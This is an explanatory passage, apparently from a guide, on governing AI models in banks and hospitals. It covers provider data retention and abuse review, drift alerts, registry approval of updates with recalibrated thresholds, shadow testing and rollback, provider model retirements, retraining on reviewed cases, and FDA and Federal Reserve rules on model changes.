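| Microsoft: models it sells directly, including OpenAI's | Prompts and answers selected for human review | Up to 30 days in 2025; no period in the current documentation | Microsoft's | Customers with an account team or in an eligible programme, if Microsoft approves |
| Google: most of its own models | Flagged prompts | Up to 90 days | Google's | Customers with a master agreement, by default |
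| Google: Claude Fable and Mythos; OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna | All prompts and answers | Up to 30 days | Google's, if flagged | Some projects, if the model's maker approves |
| AWS: Claude Fable | All prompts and answers | Up to 30 days | AWS's, if flagged | Customers eligible for Anthropic's safeguards programme, until 31 December 2026 |
| AWS: most OpenAI models | Flagged prompts and answers | Up to 30 days | Automated checks only | Eligible customers, on request |

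The 30-day figure for Microsoft comes from a February 2025 reply on Microsoft Q&A (2025). The Google rows are based on Google Cloud, and the AWS rows on AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. Even when a customer is exempt from human review, Microsoft's software may still check the customer's prompts as they arrive, and Microsoft may ask the customer to accept human review again if it finds signs of severe or repeated abuse.

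These terms can change within weeks. In early June 2026, AWS still described its abuse detection as fully automated, with no human access to prompts. Later that month, InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that customers had to let AWS send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and have people review them. AWS now does this review itself and does not share the text with Anthropic. Google requires customers who use Claude Fable 5 to enable sharing with Anthropic, according to its documentation.

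A bank can enforce its choice on data retention in its settings. AWS's *Data retention* explains that a customer can set Bedrock to keep nothing, and that requests to any model that requires retention will then fail. The setting covers only one AWS region at a time, so a bank that configures only Frankfurt gets each model's default terms in Dublin. An organisation-wide policy can prevent staff from choosing a looser setting. A bank should test its retention setting before changing models, because a setting stricter than the new model allows could stop the agent altogether.

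Banks and hospitals ask for exemption mainly because the law or their contracts restrict who may see their files. Microsoft acknowledges that some customers lack the right to let it store and read their prompts. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, which draws on talks with more than 100 organisations, also gives practical reasons. A company that lets another firm hold its data may have to notify all its customers and change its contracts. Many regulated companies also want flagged material sent to their own employees, who already have the training and clearance to see it.

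Anthropic keeps the text because some misuse becomes visible only across many sessions and accounts, for example when a thief uses an employee's stolen login. Its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards programme, which it began introducing in autumn 2026, tries to meet both concerns. The customer can keep the records in its own cloud storage under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans them and sends any alert to the customer's staff, so Anthropic's employees need not read anything. Until the programme is ready, Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes a temporary option for eligible customers to use the Fable models for internal business applications with no retention.

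A bank that joins the programme has another queue of alerts to review. Its fraud team may paste scam emails into a model every day, and some of those could set off the same alerts as a real fraudster. The bank needs reviewers who can tell its own staff from fraudsters, and it should plant test alerts among the real ones to check whether reviewers still read each alert after the first 50.

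## Approving a model update before release

Thresholds, correction rates and bias test results each apply to one version of a model. If the hypothetical lender replaces that version, its old figures may no longer hold, and somebody has to decide whether the new version may go into use. Approving a bad update can harm hundreds of applicants in a month, far more than the one harmed when an officer misjudges a loan file.

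### From drift alert to registry

An update often starts with drift, a change in the cases a model receives or in how those cases turn out. Monitoring software looks for it by comparing recent applications with the training data. A common measure, the population stability index, adds up the following over all categories of applicant:

(new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share).

Suppose the share of self-employed applicants doubles from 10% to 20%, while the share of employees falls from 90% to 80%. The population stability index is 0.069 + 0.012, or about 0.08. Many lenders ignore values below 0.1, so they would not investigate this change even if the model made poor predictions for self-employed applicants.

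AWS's Model Monitor no longer takes new customers, and the code samples AWS offers in its place can also miss such a change. One sample sends an alert when more than 30% of the input variables have drifted, and a simpler one does so when more than 5% have. In a model with 20 variables, at least seven would have to drift to trigger the first alert and two to trigger the second, so a change in a single variable would trigger neither unless the lender had listed it as critical in the simpler sample. The lender should also track the approval rate and the share of cases going to review, which can reveal a problem within days, whereas repayment data takes months.

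An alert is a reason to investigate before retraining. If a credit union changes the layout of its statements and the document software starts misreading them, incomes will appear to have changed. Retraining on those figures would make the model treat the errors as normal data.

If retraining is the right response, the pipeline trains a new version, tests it automatically on applications more recent than its training data, and enters it in a model registry. AWS's *Model Registration Deployment with Model Registry* describes the registry as a catalogue that groups the versions a bank has trained for one problem. Each entry can hold the version's test results, origins and approval status, which can start as "pending". AWS's *Update the Approval Status of a Model* explains that changing this status triggers the next step for customers who use AWS's project templates.

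| Change of status | What the pipeline does |
|---|---|
| Pending to approved | Deploys that version |
| Pending to rejected | Nothing |
| Rejected to approved | Deploys that version |
| Approved to rejected | Deploys the latest version that still has approved status |

One click therefore starts the release, so a bank that wants a trial period has to build one in. The pipeline can also set the approval status itself after an automatic test, in which case no person approves the release.

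The bank also has to choose an approver, who should come from outside the team that built the model. In AWS's *Register a model version in the SageMaker AI model registry*, data scientists or the operations team evaluate the version and approve or reject it, so the people who built a model could approve their own work. HKU SPACE's *Build an Amazon SageMaker Model Registry approval and promotion workflow*, a tutorial on the site of a Hong Kong adult education school, has separate approvals for development, testing and live use. The approver receives test results by email before each promotion, and those results need to be detailed enough to judge the model.

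### What the approver should see

Suppose the lender's retrained model is right 95% of the time, up from 94%. It is also more confident, so fewer cases score below the threshold of 0.80. The table assumes that officers still fix 60% of the errors they see and overturn 5% of correct outputs.

| | Current model, threshold 0.80 | Update, threshold 0.80 | Update, threshold 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model errors | 600 | 500 | 500 |
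| Cases in the queue | 1,500 | 600 | 1,500 |
| Errors in the queue | 360 | 120 | 260 |
| Capture rate | 60% | 24% | 52% |
| Errors corrected | 216 | 72 | 156 |
| Right outputs overturned | 57 | 24 | 62 |
| Errors left after review | 441 | 452 | 406 |

Keeping the old threshold would raise the number of unreviewed errors from 240 to 380 and leave the lender with 11 more errors at the end of the month than before. Of the outputs that take effect without review, 96.0% would be right, compared with 97.2% now, even though the updated model is more accurate overall. An approver who saw only the accuracy figure and the shorter queue would think the update improved quality and saved 180 hours of work.

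Raising the threshold to 0.90 would bring the queue back to 1,500 cases and make the update better than the current model. The approver should therefore approve a model and a threshold together, which requires a new calibration table, the expected queue size and an estimate of the errors that would bypass the queue.

The approver also needs the flipped cases, the past applications on which the two versions disagree. Suppose the lender runs both versions on last month's 10,000 applications and 400 outcomes flip. Because the only possible outputs are "approve" and "refuse", exactly one version is right in each flipped case, and in every other case both are right or both are wrong. The lender can therefore measure the change in accuracy by rechecking only the 400 flipped cases, which takes 80 hours, instead of all 10,000 applications, which would take 2,000. In this example, the recheck finds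 that the update is right in 250 of the flipped cases and the current model in 150.

Sorting the errors by group can change the decision. Suppose the update reduces wrongful refusals in group A from 200 to 110 (4% to 2.2%) but increases them in group B from 200 to 210 (11.4% to 12%). The gap between the groups' rates widens from 7.4 to 9.8 percentage points. The approver should send the update back with the flipped refusals from group B, because reviewing those files is the quickest way to find out what the new version learned.

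A lender can test its approvers much as it tests its officers, by occasionally submitting a model version with a known fault and seeing whether they reject it. The fault might be a threshold that sends almost nothing to review. The pipeline must keep that version from going live even if an approver accepts it.

### Trial, gradual release and rollback

A test on past applications misses recent changes, such as a document layout that appeared last week. A shadow test can catch these by running the new version on live applications alongside the current one. The lender stores the new version's outputs without acting on them. If the lender receives 10,000 applications a month, a one-month test produces 10,000 pairs of outputs to compare. Loan officers should not see the new version's outputs, because that could change their decisions. If the new version is an agent, the lender also has to disconnect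 its tools, or the test could repeat real actions, such as paying a supplier twice.

The lender can then let the new version decide a random 5% of applications before releasing it more widely. One month would cover 500 applications, too few to confirm the gain in accuracy. The lender would expect about 25 model errors with the update and 30 with the current model, a difference that chance often produces. But it would quickly notice that 30 of the 500 cases went to review instead of 75.

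A limited release can also reveal practical faults. The AI Wire's *Microsoft Foundry details six-phase process for migrating LLM models* (2026) summarises Microsoft's example of a fictional online shop, where a limited release exposed slow responses that earlier tests had missed. The shop went back to the old model for the part that customers wait for and kept the new one for text it prepares in advance.

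Rollback returns all cases to the earlier version. With AWS's templates, changing version 7 from approved to rejected redeploys the latest version that still has approved status. If the lender had replaced version 6 because it was biased but left it approved, rolling back version 7 would put the biased version back into service. Staff may also need to restore the threshold by hand, from 0.90 for version 7 to 0.80 for version 6, unless the registry stores each version's threshold with it.

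A rollback does not undo decisions that have already taken effect. The lender should store the model version with every decision so that it can list the applicants refused under the withdrawn version and look at their files again.

### When the provider changes the model

The lender trains its own scoring model, but a bank that uses a large language model to read statements or draft letters usually rents it from a cloud company. The provider can replace the model while the bank's prompts, code and threshold stay the same. The new model may leave out a field or write more cautious summaries without causing an error message. Its confidence scores may also be much higher or lower, as scores differed between models in the test on satellite data, so the same threshold could send far fewer or far more cases to review.

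Customers can limit this by pinning a version, which means staying on it until the provider retires it. Under the alternative, automatic upgrade, the provider moves the application to a newer model. The table shows the rules at the three large providers, based on documentation from 2026.

| Service | Can the customer pin a version? | Life and notice | What happens at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Foundry | Yes, until retirement | 18 months by policy, but about 12 for some models; at least 60 days' notice | Requests fail or go to a newer model, depending on the customer's setting |
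| Amazon Bedrock | Yes, until end of life | Usually 6 months' notice, but 45 days for some newer models | Requests fail |
| Google's Gemini API for developers | Only until Google redirects requests | Two and four weeks' notice in two recent cases | Requests go to a newer model under the old name |
| Google Cloud | Yes, until retirement | Varies by model; no new access in the last month | Requests fail |

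On Microsoft's cloud, customers with standard deployments choose whether to upgrade as soon as a new default version is available, only when the current version expires, or never. Microsoft gives at least two weeks' notice before it changes a default, and lets customers switch back until the old version retires. Customers who choose "never" get errors once their version retires, and Microsoft grants no extensions. Customers have less control over preview models, which Microsoft upgrades or ends with as little as 30 days' notice.

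The 18-month life is no longer typical of OpenAI's newer models. On Microsoft's June 2026 schedule, GPT-5.1 had about 18 months, but GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had about 12. Microsoft measured its improved confidence scores for document reading on several models, including GPT-5.2, which was due to be retired on 12 December 2026. A bank that set its thresholds for GPT-5.2 would have to set them again within a year.

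Automatic upgrades can also happen before customers can test the new model under the same conditions. On 31 March 2026, Microsoft retired two versions of GPT-4o and moved its regional deployments in eight locations to GPT-5.1, which had not been available for regional deployment anywhere before that date. A bank that used a regional deployment to keep its processing in Sweden could have tested GPT-5.1 beforehand only through another type of deployment, perhaps with anonymised files.

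Amazon never moves customers to a new model automatically. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* promises at least 12 months of availability and six months' notice for models that joined Bedrock before 7 September 2026, although prices may rise after the first three months of the notice period. AWS's list shows exceptions. Customers using Claude 3 Haiku in Mumbai, Seoul and Singapore had about five weeks' notice, from 10 October to 13 November. For models launched since 7 September, AWS's *Model lifecycle* tells customers to look up the notice period on each model's information card. A hospital should check that period before it builds anything on the model.

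AWS customers may lose access to a model in its notice period if they do not use it for 15 days. A bank that keeps an old model only for rollback should therefore send it a few test files every week.

Google's Gemini API gives customers the least control over model updates. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash in August 2026 and began routing requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash on 8 October. According to *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* on Releasebot, a site that republishes software announcements, Google announced on 2 November that it would route requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash from 1 December. In June, however, Google's *Gemini deprecations* had recommended Gemini 3.1 Pro as the replacement, so customers who tested it in advance would have tested a different model from the one Google chose.

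These announcements concern the developer service, and Google Cloud has had different rules. According to its May 2026 documentation, requests to a retired model fail, so a bank would at least notice the retirement. But Google Cloud offers model names that always point to the latest stable version, which banks and hospitals should avoid for credit or medical work. A model update can also change how settings work. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* warn that Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores custom values for temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary. A hospital that had set a low temperature to get consistent summaries would lose that control without an error message.

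### What a customer can test, and when

A bank can test a new model on its own cases, even though it cannot inspect the provider's training data. *Model Upgrade and Migration Strategy for Microsoft Foundry* (Nagvekar, 2026) recommends upgrading regulated applications manually, after explicit certification, and testing every candidate model on the same set of cases. The post's sample code grades answers already written in the test file, so a bank must change it to collect and grade the new model's answers.

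The sample code measures relevance, safety and whether an answer matches its source. A bank also needs to know whether the new model returns every field the bank's program needs, how many cases would fall below the threshold, and how often the outcome changes. For generated letters or clinical summaries, people have to rate the drafts again, which takes 25 hours for 300 drafts at five minutes each.

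Microsoft makes a replacement model available for testing about 90 days before it retires the old one, but only in its global service. Customers who reserve capacity in a particular region get it about 30 days before retirement and must make the switch themselves. A month of shadow testing, a recheck of the flipped cases and a month of gradual release would take up most of the 90 days. A bank should therefore plan from the retirement date, which Microsoft sets when it launches a model, rather than wait for the 60-day notice.

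If the tests are not finished in time, the bank must either use an untested model or go without one. For loan decisions, it is safer to let the requests fail and send the files to officers, if there are enough officers to review them. A hospital can also go without a model for drafting letters, since doctors can write them without help. A bank or hospital that cannot accept forced changes could run a downloadable model on servers it controls, but it would have to maintain and secure the model itself.

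Whichever service it uses, the customer should send the same 50 test cases to the live model every day and investigate any sudden change in the answers. When Google redirects a model name to a different model, such a change may be the first sign for a customer who missed the announcement.

### Training on reviewers' answers

Retraining needs cases with known answers. Officers at the hypothetical lender provide answers for 1,500 cases a month, but nobody reviews the other 8,500 because they score above the threshold. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because only some cases have answers and those cases are not a random sample.

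If the lender fills the gap with the model's own outputs, the model's 240 confident errors enter the training data as correct answers, and the new version learns to repeat them. Testing on the same records hides the problem. The current model disagrees with the records only in the 273 cases that officers overrode, so it appears to be right 97.3% of the time when its true accuracy is 94%. A perfect model would disagree with all 441 wrong records and score 95.6%, so an approver who relied on this test would reject it in favor of the current model.

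If the lender trained on the reviewed cases alone, the model would learn only from cases the current version found difficult, and 201 of the 1,500 answers (13%) are wrong. It would also learn the officers' habits. If they tend to refuse restaurants because one restaurant defaulted, the new version will recommend refusing restaurants, and an officer who sees that recommendation will take it as confirmation.

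Hospitals have the same problem with generated text. In the simulation with faulty draft replies to patients, many doctors sent the drafts unedited. A hospital that trained a model on such messages would be treating the faulty drafts as good examples.

The best remedy is to train on the random sample of unreviewed cases that the lender already needs to measure its capture rate. A 5% sample has 425 cases, and each represents 20 unreviewed cases, so the lender can give each one 20 times the weight in training. Careful checking of the sample matters even more here because the weighting also multiplies the officers' mistakes. Each monthly sample contains only about 12 confident errors, but a year's samples contain about 140, enough to show some patterns.

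The lender should also record where each answer came from. An answer that an officer gave without seeing the model's output is better training data than one that confirms the output, and an output that nobody reviewed should not count as an answer. The lender must keep planted cases out of the training data because they contain deliberately wrong outputs. The lender should set aside part of the random sample for testing and never train on it.

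None of this shows whether refused applicants would have repaid. The lender could find out only by lending to a few of them, at the cost calculated for the bias test.

### Changes the FDA authorises in advance

An American manufacturer of medical software normally has to apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. This discourages frequent retraining. Under a law passed in December 2022, the FDA can authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new application. The FDA's guidance of December 2024 recommends that a plan for AI software contain:

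- a description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make;
- a protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and how updates will reach users;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the protocol controls those risks.

An early example is Caption Guidance, software that helps the person holding an ultrasound probe record usable images of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020. In one supporting study, eight nurses who were not ultrasound experts recorded images with the software, and five cardiologists judged their quality. In its 2021 action plan for AI software, the FDA noted that the manufacturer had used a predetermined change control plan for future modifications.

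For software like this, a plan might allow retraining on additional scans if, in a test designed beforehand, the new version helped nurses obtain usable images at least as often as the old one did. The plan could not allow the company to turn the software into a tool that diagnoses heart disease, because that would be a new intended use.

The FDA reviews the protocol once and does not check the results of each update before release. A hospital could therefore receive a version that passed the manufacturer's tests but works less well on its own patients. The hospital should ask the supplier for advance notice, test results by patient group and a way to restore the old version. It should then run both versions on its own stored images. The choice of test also matters. The updated software from the Swedish screening trial was better only at scoring cancers that radiologists already find, so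 a plan that tested only those cancers would have counted the update as a clear success.

### What bank regulators expect when a model changes

American bank regulators do not ask lenders to submit a plan for changing their credit models. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which contains the text of SR 26-2, leaves decisions about model changes to the bank. The timing and depth of validation depend on several factors, including the "frequency and scope of model changes". The 2011 guidance was firmer, stating that material changes should also undergo validation.

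Under the new text, a bank should consider adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping a model when its performance deviates meaningfully from expectations. A bank may also use a model before validation is complete if the business need is urgent. In that case, the Federal Reserve considers it sound practice to inform the relevant people of the model's limitations and to add controls, such as limits on its use or closer monitoring. For the hypothetical lender, that could mean sending every refusal by the new version to an officer until the validators finish.

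A bank should still monitor a model that a vendor supplies and compare its outputs with real outcomes, so an update to a bought scoring model needs the same attention as an update to one the bank trained. The bank has to set its own rules for the language models that the guidance leaves out, and a provider can replace those models at two weeks' notice.

A bank could write its own version of the FDA's plan, with its validators agreeing in advance which tests each kind of change needs.

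| Change | Needed before release |
|---|---|
| Same model and variables, newer data | Automatic tests, a new calibration table, bias test, recheck of flipped cases |
| New variable or a new source of data | The same, plus a month of shadow testing |
| Different kind of model, or a new language model from the provider | The same, plus full validation and new ratings of any generated text |

A person outside the development team would approve all three. The plan should also set limits that apply to every change. For example, an update that lowers the estimated capture rate by more than 5 points, or widens the gap in wrongful refusals, would go to full validation even if the lender had only retrained the same model on newer data. The validators should set these limits before anyone sees the new version's results, because a team that has spent two months on an update will be tempted to choose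 limits that the update meets.
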